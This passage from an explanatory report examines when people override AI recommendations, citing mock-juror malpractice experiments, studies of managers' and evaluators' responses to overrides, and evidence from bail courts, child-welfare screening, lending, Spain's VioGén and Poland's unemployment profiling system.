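The experiments asked individuals for a quick opinion on a short written story. A real jury hears witnesses for days or weeks and must reach a verdict together, which could make the AI's influence larger. A moderate change in individual opinions can become a large change in the balance of a jury. If 12 jurors were drawn at random from the people in the brain-bleed experiment, a majority would initially favour the patient in about 56 percent of juries without AI, and in about 92 percent when the AI had flagged the bleed. These figures are not predictions of verdicts, because jurors often change their minds during deliberation and many courts require more than a simple majority.

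Expert witnesses could reduce the effect. An expert for the radiologist could explain why the software often mistakes harmless features for blood, which would probably help at least as much as giving the error rate alone. The patient's expert would reply that any competent radiologist would have looked again after a warning. Tobia and colleagues suggest that jurors might generally defer to whichever expert favoured the AI, but no participants in these experiments heard from an expert.

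As of late 2026, no published judgment or settlement appears to have depended on a professional's decision to override an AI recommendation. Experts told Bettelheim in November that few precedents show how AI might change malpractice liability in fields like radiology. Such claims may still have been made, because most malpractice cases settle out of court and out of public view, and those that go to trial can take years.

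Tobia and colleagues point out that juries influence settlements too, because both sides base their offers on what they expect to happen at trial. A hospital's lawyer who has read the brain-bleed study might well advise paying more to settle a case in which the radiologist dismissed a correct flag, so the radiologist could suffer for the override even if the case never reached a jury.

The evidence is also narrow, because all four experiments concern doctors and together use only three medical cases. US judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their bail decisions, so they are more likely to lose an election over a wrong override than to pay damages. Nurses can be sued, but the hospitals that employ them will usually be liable as well.

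### What doctors should write down

The medical boards' federation advises doctors who depart from an AI recommendation to document their reasons and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly. Doctors who follow the recommendation should also be able to give a reason, but the federation doesn't specifically tell them to write it down. In both cases, it says the record should show how the doctor used the AI's output. The guidance is not binding, as the legal news site JD Supra notes, but the federation represents 71 medical boards, which can discipline doctors.

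The federation says that a doctor's reason for disagreeing with the AI should generally be that following it would not uphold the standard of care. Read literally, this is surprisingly strict and would discourage a good deal of ordinary clinical judgement, because two treatments can both be acceptable. For example, a doctor might prefer a slightly less effective drug because the patient is unlikely to tolerate the side effects of the one the AI recommended. Many competent doctors would prescribe either, so the doctor could not honestly write that following the AI would have been substandard.

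The federation also expects doctors to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the AI reached its recommendation, even if the algorithm is too complex to follow step by step. Many doctors will find that difficult. Explaining what they saw in the patient is much easier. A radiologist might write, "Looked again after AI flag. Bright area is calcification, unchanged since March scan." This note takes a few seconds to type, shows that the radiologist took the warning seriously, and gives a reason that another expert can check. A less certain radiologist could also recommend a repeat scan in the note.

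Bernstein and his co-author Brian Sheppard, a law professor, also stress careful documentation, according to AJMC's *AI in Radiology* (2026). Published advice from malpractice insurers on how to record a disagreement with an AI is hard to find, although they have a financial interest in the subject.

No experiment has tested whether a written reason reduces blame. The result for two readings suggests it might, since jurors were more lenient when they could see that the radiologist had taken care. A note can also hurt the doctor's defense by proving the doctor saw the warning. But if the hospital stores the AI's findings, a lawyer can often prove this without a note, and a doctor who wrote nothing will have to reconstruct the reason years later.

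### A shield for doctors

In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, set out a framework that divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November, it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*).

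A company whose software gives dangerous advice should pay for some of the damage, but a liability shield for injuries caused by AI products would mainly protect doctors who accept bad recommendations. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag might get no protection, because the software worked as intended. This would widen the gap in liability between the two kinds of mistake and give doctors even more reason to accept recommendations they doubt. Something similar seems to have happened in Kentucky, where judges became more lenient once the legislature shared the blame for lenient decisions.

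Lawmakers could avoid this by also protecting doctors who examined the patient and recorded a reasonable ground for overriding the AI. Some bills would instead limit a company's use of the defense that a worker should have overridden its software.

The AMA also wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. That would do more for doctors who override, because it would give them the error rates that made mock jurors more sympathetic. It would also help them before anything went wrong, since a radiologist who knows how often a tool raises false alarms can better judge when to dismiss an alert.

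## How managers and colleagues judge people who follow or reject the AI

A jury hears only about overrides that ended in an injury, but a manager may see all of them, and decides who gets a bonus, a promotion or another contract. The manager may consider an employee who often overrides the AI reckless, or someone whose judgement is worth paying for, and may consider one who never does dependable or replaceable. Researchers have found career pressure both to override the AI and to accept its recommendations, but they have documented the pressure to override much better.

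### Smaller bonuses for people who override

Mirko Kremer of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management, and Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam of the Berlin business school ESMT, used a laboratory experiment to study the pressure to accept AI recommendations. A decision-maker chose whether to follow a model's recommendation, and a manager then set the decision-maker's bonus. Depending on the version of the experiment, the manager could see all of the recommendations, just one or none. Managers paid people less for departing from the AI, reportedly even when those people had used their own knowledge to reach a better decision and a better outcome. The fullest public account of the experiment is a press release on the ResponseSource wire.

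That last claim got most of the attention. Workplace Journal used it as the headline of a 2025 article, *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct*. In *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*, TechRadar wrote that workers "are now being penalized", although the researchers ran an experiment and did not observe any real workplace.

Nobody can check the claim from the public record. The release doesn't give the number of participants or the bonus amounts, and readers have to ask a publicist for the paper. No published version appears to exist. A 2024 CV from de Véricourt lists no paper with Nikpayam, but it includes unfinished work called "Delegated decisions and blame to Humans and Machines", which may be the same project.

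The claim is unclear without the figures. It could mean that a correct override earned less than a correct acceptance, which would be a fairly mild bias, or that it earned less than a mistaken acceptance, which would mean that managers valued following the AI more than success. A "better decision" could also be one that had better odds but turned out badly.

The stronger versions would be surprising, because people usually give a lot of weight to results. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated a classic experiment in which participants judge a doctor's decision to operate on a man with a heart condition. On a scale from −3 to 3, they gave the decision an average of 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died, even though the failed operation had carried a lower risk of death (2 percent instead of 8 percent). If Kremer's managers saw a good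 result and still cut the bonus, the AI's recommendation must have outweighed a strong habit of rewarding success.

The managers may have had a sensible reason. A manager who trusts the software could see a successful override as a lucky guess, and pay less for luck than for good method. The researchers instead blame an over-reliance on AI, and recommend that managers get better at understanding and evaluating its advice. That could help, but a manager who punishes every visible disagreement might then notice more disagreements to punish. The versions of the experiment in which managers saw fewer recommendations should help test this, but the release doesn't give their results separately.

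Cutting someone's bonus for every override discourages them from overriding the AI even when they are certain it is wrong, just as paperwork does. The deviation penalty does not have this effect because it punishes only wrong overrides.

### Blame and regret

An employee who accepts a recommendation can share the blame for a mistake with the machine. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on organisational responsibility for algorithmic decisions, describes a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl. Its results imply that people can shift blame for a bad outcome more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to another person. This fits the reputational cover that Albright proposed for judges in Kentucky. But the study examined delegating a task rather than reviewing a recommendation, so it is only indirect evidence about overrides.

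Someone who overrides the AI loses the protection from blame that comes with following it, and may also feel worse afterwards. Where everyone follows the software, an employee who rejected it and was wrong can easily imagine having done the usual thing, while one who followed it and was wrong can think that anyone would have done the same. This is a plausible source of regret, but testing it would require an experiment that changed what colleagues normally do and kept the recommendation and the outcome the same.

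Expecting to be judged can also make people more careful. *Computer Says No* cites work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that people examine decisions more thoroughly when they feel accountable for them, which reduces automation bias. The effect presumably depends on what employees expect to be asked. They have a reason to check the AI's advice if they expect questions about the quality of a decision, but a reason to accept it if they expect to explain why they didn't follow the system.

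### Overriding to look skilled

Career concerns can also make people reject good advice. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a workplace where some workers predict better than an algorithm and others predict worse. Workers know which kind they are, but their manager does not. Workers care only about how the manager judges their skill, which the manager does by looking at the algorithm's recommendation, the worker's choice and, once it is known, the right answer.

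The employer wants weaker workers to follow the algorithm and stronger workers to use their own judgment. Weitzner proves that this arrangement cannot last. If only strong workers overrode the algorithm, any override would show that a worker was skilled, even if the override turned out to be wrong. Weaker workers would then have a reason to override it too.

Suppose the algorithm is right 70 percent of the time, weaker workers are right 60 percent of the time and stronger ones 80 percent, and their mistakes are independent of the algorithm's. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a weaker worker disagrees with the algorithm 460 times and is right in 180 of them, or about 39 percent. A stronger worker disagrees 380 times and is right in 240 of them, or about 63 percent. When they disagree with the algorithm, the weaker worker should therefore always follow it and the stronger one should always override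 it.

The table below shows the manager's beliefs, calculated from Weitzner's equations, if half of the workers are strong. The middle column shows what the manager would believe if only strong workers overrode the AI. The last column shows the manager's beliefs once weaker workers have adjusted.

| What the manager sees | Chance the worker is strong, if only strong workers override | Chance the worker is strong, once weaker workers override too |
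|---|---|---|
| Override, right | 100% | 60% |
| Override, wrong | 100% | 36% |
| Acceptance, right | 44% | 55% |
| Acceptance, wrong | 17% | 30% |

In the last column, the manager still thinks slightly better of a worker who overrode the algorithm than of one who accepted its recommendation with the same result. Weaker workers are usually wrong when they disagree with it, and a wrong override looks worse than a right acceptance. They therefore sometimes follow the algorithm when they disagree, but only about 11 percent of the time.

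This wastes most of the algorithm's value. On average, the workers would be right 70 percent of the time without it and 75 percent if everyone used it efficiently. With career concerns, they are right 70.6 percent of the time. In another of Weitzner's examples, the workers do worse than the algorithm alone. Weaker workers are right 55 percent of the time on their own, stronger workers 62 percent, and the algorithm 60 percent. As a group, the workers are right only 58.5 percent of the time, even though they can all see the algorithm's answer.

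In Weitzner's model, a correct override earns the most credit from the manager, but Kremer's managers reportedly paid less for it. The manager in the model draws perfect conclusions about skill and doesn't otherwise care whether someone agreed with the software, while real managers may simply dislike disagreement. The model also assumes that workers know exactly how good they are. Many weaker workers probably think they are strong, and if so, they would override too often even if nobody was watching.

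### When an evaluator can see who relied on the AI

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested whether people follow AI less when someone with influence over their next job can see them following it. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as bear, knife and truck. For each image, workers picked a category, saw the AI's answer, and could switch to it if the two differed. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

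The job paid $10, and 30 percent of the workers would get an offer to repeat it for $20. The offers depended partly on a score from an HR specialist. The specialist saw how many of each worker's final answers were correct and, for two-thirds of the workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew that the specialist had instructions to consider only how accurate each worker would be if they repeated the job with the same AI help.

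| | Switching hidden from the evaluator | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, when it differed from their own | 64% | 56% |
| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Knowing that the specialist could see their switching led workers to make about two fewer switches and one more mistake over 50 images. They also spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog calculated that randomly reversing 14 percent of the hidden group's switches would have reduced accuracy by almost the same amount.

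Workers were randomly assigned to the groups, so the experiment is strong evidence that being watched changed their decisions. The effect is much smaller than in the numerical example from Weitzner's model. Almog's workers still switched to the AI's recommendation in more than half of their disagreements with it, compared with only 11 percent for the weaker workers in Weitzner's example.

Almog told half of the workers in the visible group that the specialist already knew about their solid track records, but they relied on the AI no more than the rest of the group did. In a later questionnaire, workers often said that this reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. The effect was also similar for people with long and short histories on the platform, although one might expect newcomers to worry more about their reputations.

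To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose a compliment to appear in their public feedback. Among workers who expected the feedback to reveal whether they had used the AI more than average, 25.8 percent chose "confidence in your own judgment" over effort or skill, compared with 11.9 percent of workers whose AI use was hidden. Almog concludes that people worry about seeming unsure of themselves. But the instructions had reminded the first group that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, which could have influenced their choice. Effort was still the most popular compliment in both groups.

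The workers had good reason to expect a penalty, at least from each other. Almog asked 93 workers returning for the second job to score other workers' profiles. Their bonus depended partly on how well a partner they rated highly would do. The raters added one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of switching, so three extra switches lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

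Part of that penalty may have been reasonable. If two workers finished with the same accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more images right unaided. But the partner would have the AI's help again in the second job, and no worker was as accurate alone as the AI. For the same reason, the results may not apply to jobs where people often know more than the software. In those jobs, reluctance to rely on it could improve people's decisions.

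The attitude extends beyond freelancers. Almog cites a study by Haiyang Yang and colleagues in which physicians thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. Asking a chatbot for help differs somewhat from accepting an alert, but doctors who do either may worry that colleagues will wonder what they contributed.

### Both pressures on the same worker

Overriding could earn an employee a reputation for skill but also lose them part of a bonus. Weitzner doesn't consider this, but the model can be extended to show when the two pressures would cancel out. In the example with 60, 70 and 80 percent, suppose a worker's next salary rises by $100 for every percentage point of the manager's confidence that the worker is strong. If only strong workers override, a weaker worker who disagrees with the algorithm can expect to add $10,000 to their next salary by overriding and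 about $3,400 by accepting.

If the manager deducts a fixed sum for every override, weaker workers stop overriding once the deduction reaches about $6,600, and stronger workers stop at about $7,300. The employer therefore has to set the deduction between these two figures, because a slightly larger one would also deter the stronger workers, whose disagreement is valuable.

A deduction only for wrong overrides separates weaker workers from stronger ones much better, because weaker workers are wrong in 61 percent of their disagreements with the AI and stronger workers in 37 percent. Weaker workers stop overriding when the deduction reaches about $10,900, and stronger workers stop at about $19,800. With a deduction between those amounts, weaker workers follow the AI and stronger workers keep overriding it, as the employer wants.

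No employer could calculate the right deduction, and the example leaves out workers who misjudge their own ability. But it suggests that punishing mistakes can sometimes counteract the urge to show off, and that punishing correct overrides as well is a poor way to do this. If Kremer's managers punished both, they discouraged good judgement almost as much as bad.

### Which pressure is likely to be stronger

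No experiment appears to have compared the two pressures directly, so any claim about when each one is stronger is inferred from the models and from studies of one pressure at a time.

A manager who never sees the AI's recommendation can't reward or punish anyone for departing from it. Weitzner considers showing the recommendation only to the worker, but points out that the people who maintain the algorithm will want to see its output. The employer would also lose a way of learning who is skilled, and might be tempted to look at the recommendations later despite promising not to.

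The timing of a manager's review probably matters as much as the manager's access to the records. A hospital that opens the alert log only after a patient has died sees, like a jury, only cases that ended badly, so its staff have good reason to accept the AI's recommendations. A department head who receives a monthly list of override rates doesn't see individual mistakes, but does see who never disagrees with the AI. Employees who want to impress the department head may override more often, unless the employer has set a target for following the AI.

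The pressure to accept an AI's recommendation also depends on whether people get credit when they reject it and turn out to be right. If a company treasurer rejects the software's cash-flow forecast, everyone will know within months who was closer, so a skilled treasurer can build a reputation by disagreeing. A judge who rejects advice to detain someone gets little credit if the release goes well, so judges should feel more pressure to accept.

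Managers sometimes never find out whether the employee or the AI was right, so they have to rely on their general opinion of the AI. That opinion can stay wrong for a long time. *Is your machine better than you?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2022) models a decision-maker who supervises a machine and tries to learn which of them is better. In some situations the decision-maker never learns which is better and keeps regularly overruling the machine. In others, the decision-maker wrongly concludes that the machine is better. A manager who made that mistake would see a good override as insubordination.

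Weaker workers gain less by defying a more accurate system. In the earlier example, when weaker workers disagree with the algorithm, they follow it about 5 percent of the time if its accuracy is 65 percent, and about 23 percent of the time if its accuracy is 79 percent. Even with the more accurate algorithm, they reject good advice more than three quarters of the time. Managers' beliefs about the system may matter more than its real accuracy, as with the mock jurors who became more forgiving after learning how often an AI raised false alarms.

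The pressure to accept or override the AI should also depend on the job. An insurance reviewer with 150 cases to clear in a shift isn't expected to show exceptional skill on any one of them, and each override slows the work down, so the pressure to accept should usually be stronger. But an employer may wonder why it needs an investment analyst whose recommendations always match the software's. Weitzner expects the urge to override to matter most in consequential decisions that are not too frequent, since a manager who sees many decisions soon learns how skilled someone is. Almog's results cast some doubt on this, because the freelancers overrode good advice in a routine job even though the evaluator could see their accuracy over 50 images.

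Many employees have to satisfy people who want different things. A radiologist's colleagues may think less of someone who always agrees with the AI, while the hospital's lawyers would rather not defend a decision to dismiss its warning. The radiologist could mostly satisfy both groups by overriding the AI in minor cases, where a mistake would do little harm, and accepting its advice in serious ones. The override rate would look respectable, but the radiologist would be deferring to the AI when patients most needed independent judgement.

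## Override rates and whether overrides improve decisions

A radiologist who defers to the AI in serious cases does harm only if their own judgement would have been better. If most overrides are mistakes, an employer that makes them slow, risky or expensive may be helping patients and defendants. Researchers have tested in only a few workplaces whether overrides improve decisions, and the results are mixed.

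### How often an override has to be right

When an AI makes yes-or-no recommendations, overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are correct, because each correct override removes an error and each mistaken one adds one. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer overrides 100 of the 1,000. If 60 of the overrides are correct, the total falls from 100 errors to 80. If only 40 are correct, it rises to 120.

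Overrides improve decisions only if more than half of them are right, which is hard to achieve. Suppose an AI errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer overrides 100 of its recommendations. A reviewer who chose them at random would be right about 10 times. One who is right 40 times is four times better than chance at finding the AI's errors, but still makes the decisions worse by correcting 40 errors and adding 60. The task gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI errs in only 20 of the 1,000 cases, a reviewer who makes 100 overrides and finds all 20 errors still adds 80 new ones.

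The break-even point moves if one kind of error is worse than the other. In the earlier medical example, a missed illness was four times as bad as a needless test. A doctor who rightly rejects a recommendation to test prevents 1 unit of harm, and one who wrongly rejects it causes 4, so these overrides have to be right more than 80 percent of the time to do more good than harm. When the doctor rejects a recommendation to send the patient home, the amounts are reversed, and the overrides only have to be right more than 20 percent of the time.

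| Of 100 overrides | Both errors equally bad | Doctor rejects "test" | Doctor rejects "send home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 are right | Loss rises by 20 | Loss rises by 200 | Loss falls by 100 |
| 60 are right | Loss falls by 20 | Loss rises by 100 | Loss falls by 200 |
| Break-even point | 50% | 80% | 20% |

A hospital that wants to discourage bad overrides needs to know which recommendations its doctors reject and how often the doctors are right to reject them.

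### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

The strongest evidence against overriding comes from the bail courts of a large mid-Atlantic city. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18 percent of the algorithm's recommendations. They detained 12 percent of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

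Strict judges usually have fewer released defendants who miss court or are rearrested, because they release fewer people than lenient judges do. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had chosen which 80 percent to release.

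The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is hard to estimate because nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, just as a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. So many outcomes are missing from the bail data that the share could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, with one end of the range applying if every detained defendant would have behaved well and the other if every one would have offended.

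Angelova and colleagues could address this problem because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone the algorithm rated below a given level of risk, and what those defendants did after release shows how the whole group behaves. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released the entire group.

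In a study of pretrial release decisions, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, although the margin of error on that figure is wide. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and rearrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent.

Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9 percent missed court or were rearrested. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 percent would have done so. Since they released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply a rate of only about 9 percent for the people they jailed. That number is very imprecise, but if it is roughly right, the people the judges jailed were safer on average than the ones they released.

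The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. Judges' skill was not significantly related to how often they overrode it, so deferring to the algorithm does not explain their success. A past career in law enforcement was the only characteristic that predicted skill, and judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Experience, sex, race and political party did not predict skill.

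The better judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm ignored. The written report they worked from might mention, for example, that a defendant was homeless, mentally ill or a threat to a witness. The weaker judges gave too little weight to these warnings and too much to an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did, and mental health, drug use and finances as less important.

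The law in this city allows judges no aims at the bail stage other than preventing missed court dates and rearrests. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society. The sample size is a greater concern for the finding about the better judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that 62 judges is a small number and describes the evidence about how the best ones succeed as suggestive.

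The setting also gave the judges little chance to get information the software lacked. They generally decided before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, and the hearing lasted less than five minutes. Hart, the Nevada nurse, by contrast, was standing next to the patient and saw a dialysis catheter that the alert had not accounted for.

### Call screeners who caught false scores

The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offers a more favourable example. Since August 2016, software has given most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave the software wrong information, such as zeros where a family had a record, and some screeners saw scores that were too high or too low.

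*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment. It examined 11,802 calls from before and after the launch and compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the software should have shown.

Screeners investigated 66 percent of the calls flagged for mandatory investigation, so they overrode about a third of the flags even though each override needed approval. When the fault had caused the flag, they investigated only 57 percent. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The results of the investigations supported their choices, as the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with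 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range.

After the software launched, the screeners still investigated about 45 percent of calls, but they chose more of the high-scoring ones, and a larger share of investigations led to help for the family. They seem to have used the score only when it was informative.

The screeners also had advantages that many employees lack. They could look up the correct records in another system, and they had learned the job before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Screeners would presumably find it harder to catch a score that was wrong because of errors in the county's records, since they would be reading the same false information. Even these experienced screeners went along with more than half of the false flags, although a false flag means only that the software should have given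 a lower score, not that the child was safe.

### Lenders and bankers

Lending offers newer evidence, some of it from AI systems that use far more information than a bail score. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car loans. Loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2 percent more profit than loans underwritten by people and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so the algorithm's advantage must have come from the harder ones. This challenges the common view that software should handle routine cases and people should handle difficult ones. But the experiment compared people with an algorithm, and a person who can see the algorithm's answer may do better than either.

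Whether overrides improve decisions depends on how the person uses the algorithm. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan officers who worked with an algorithm. Wang, Zhang and Lu warn of two extremes, people who behave like "human borgs" and people who reject algorithms altogether. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), an interview with Lu, reports that officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

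This is good news for employers who want staff to question AI, but it doesn't mean more overrides are always better. The encouragement may have made officers think harder, in which case some of the benefit would come from better choices about which recommendations to accept. It may also have led them to believe that disagreeing was safe. An employer would want to know which effect was at work, because thinking harder takes time, while permission to disagree is easy to give.

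Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, come closer to explaining when an override is worthwhile. They studied a company that lends to small businesses, where officers make the final decision on an AI's recommendation. Officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they gathered and used more "soft" information, which is hard to put in a database. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. Examples of such conflicts in the study's slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, include personal connections and pressure to meet performance targets. The officers' soft information had some value even though the company's AI used 20,000 variables.

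In *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) produced investment advice for customers of a large European savings bank, some of it from an AI alone and some from an AI and a banker together. Despite concerns that people might override the AI inefficiently, the bankers did not.

These studies don't support a general rule for or against overriding. People improved on the software when they had relevant information that it lacked and no strong reason to misuse that information. But people can easily believe they have such information when they don't, as the bail judges did.

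### Spain's 95 percent

Few employers can run studies like these, so they often look at the override rate instead. A very low rate can have many explanations besides the AI being nearly always right, as two European systems show.

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions, and the software rates the risk at one of five levels, from negligible to extreme. The rating determines whether she gets follow-up calls, regular patrols or round-the-clock protection. Officers are trained to overrule the rating when the evidence warrants it, but officials said officers accept it about 95 percent of the time, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star.

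*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, traces the same figure to a 2014 source. It also reports that officers could raise a rating but not lower it, so the statistics could never include cases where an officer thought a rating was too high. Eticas concludes from the 95 percent figure that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation. They may well, but the figure would be the same if they checked every rating and seldom found one that was too low.

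Other evidence makes it less likely that officers check the scores carefully. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the score when the pandemic increased their workload. A heavier workload doesn't make the software more accurate, so time pressure is a better explanation than justified trust. A police union told the Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Raising a rating also commits the police to protecting someone, and they may not have enough officers to do it.

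Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later he killed her. Her neighbours said the police had not interviewed them, nor had the police spoken to staff at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble. The police therefore lacked information that might have led them to override the rating.

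About 14 percent of women rated as low risk, and 8 percent of those rated as negligible risk, have reported being harmed again. Of 98 women whose killings a judicial agency reviewed, 55 had one of those two ratings. The interior ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the assessment or involved a different partner. These figures show that the software misses many women in danger, but not how many of them an officer could have identified, since most women with low ratings did not report another attack. In January 2025, the government announced a new version that requires more information from the police and no longer labels anyone as facing no risk, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

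### Poland's 0.58 percent

Poland's job centres had an even lower override rate. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three groups using 24 questions about their circumstances and attitudes. It put about a third of them in the lowest group, which in practice received almost no help. The counsellor who conducted the interview could change the result.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58 percent of the results. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed at least one, so many knew how to and had seen cases that called for it. To change a result, a counsellor had to type a justification, and an on-screen message warned that the system recorded every change. The ministry could inspect these records.

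Counsellors also had very little time. There were 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, and 69 percent of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives lack of time as the main reason for the low override rate, and adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

Trust in the software is an unlikely explanation, because in an official evaluation 44 percent of job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against it on data protection grounds.

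But the counsellors deferred to the system less than the 0.58 percent override rate suggests. They filled in the answers themselves, and the unemployed person could not see the screen. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest group whatever the score. Someone who can choose the inputs has less need to override the output, and this kind of disagreement is not counted in the override rate. It also escapes review, although the rule was supposed to make changes accountable.

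*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later study of the same system, groups the influences on such oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. An override rate combines the effects of all four in one number.

### Telling trust from fear

An employer could investigate why staff accept wrong AI recommendations by testing them on old cases where the recommendation is known to be wrong. If they find the errors in a confidential exercise but accept similar ones at work, something about the workplace is stopping them from overriding the AI. If they miss the errors in both, the problem is attention or knowledge. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that better AI can make people less attentive, because they have less reason to stay alert when the software is usually right.

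The employer could also make overriding easier for a while without changing the software. Poland's ministry, for example, could have stopped requiring a typed justification in a random half of its job centres.

| | Staff check, and the AI is usually right | Staff have stopped checking | Staff are afraid or too busy to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Low | Low | Low |
| Errors found in a confidential test | Most | Few | Most |
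| Overrides when they become cheaper | Little change | Little change | Rise |

Real workplaces will contain a mixture of all three. The Spanish researcher Ujué Agudo suggested to the Times that people record their own decision before they see the recommendation. This would show how often they change their minds but not why, since a sensible person often should change their mind after seeing good advice.

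If staff do override more often when doing so carries less professional risk, the employer still has to check whether the additional overrides are right. The average quality of past overrides is a poor guide to this. Staff who override only when they are certain may have an excellent record, but the additional overrides would come from cases they previously left alone, which may be much less clear-cut.

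### Which costs stop the right overrides

Suppose the reviewer from the first example is one of the weaker ones, with 40 correct overrides and 60 mistaken, and the employer increases the professional penalty for overriding.

| Effect of the new cost | Correct overrides left | Mistaken overrides left | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Stops half of all overrides | 20 | 30 | 110 |
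| Stops every override | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Stops 10 correct and 45 mistaken overrides | 30 | 15 | 85 |

When at least half of a reviewer's overrides are wrong, professional consequences that stop the same share of good and bad overrides can never make the reviewer more accurate than the AI alone. With a better reviewer, they increase errors. If the AI alone would make 100 errors and the reviewer overrides it 100 times, 60 of them correctly, 80 errors remain. Stopping half of the correct overrides and half of the mistaken ones would raise that to 90. An employer should therefore want consequences that deter mistaken overrides much more than correct ones.

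An adherence target fails this test badly because it counts both kinds of override the same way. In the bail study, the more skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less skilled ones, so a limit on overrides would have restrained both groups about equally.

In theory, time and paperwork are somewhat better at screening out bad overrides. People are more likely to put up with a form or a phone call when they feel sure, so these burdens should remove the most doubtful overrides first. This works only if people who feel sure are usually right. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant after hearing about somebody else's violent crime may feel very sure. Under a quota, whether a reviewer overrides the AI also depends on how much time they have to spare, which is unrelated to whether the AI is wrong.

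Requiring a supervisor's permission can make overrides more selective if the supervisor looks at the case. Allegheny's screeners needed approval to dismiss a mandatory flag, and they still dismissed false flags more often than flags in general. The study can't show how many good overrides the rule prevented, but the rule clearly allowed many. A supervisor who approves every request, or none, would add delay without improving the choice of which recommendations to override.

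Penalizing only mistaken overrides seems the best-targeted penalty, and it can restrain people who override to look skilled. But the penalty can easily be too large. In the medical example, the deviation penalty raised the break-even point for rejecting a test from 80 to 90 percent, which prevents some helpful overrides. The penalty also applies only to mistakes that somebody discovers, so it rarely affects a judge who jails a defendant who would have behaved if released. Closer scrutiny can also reduce overrides without improving results much, as Angelova and colleagues found around elections.

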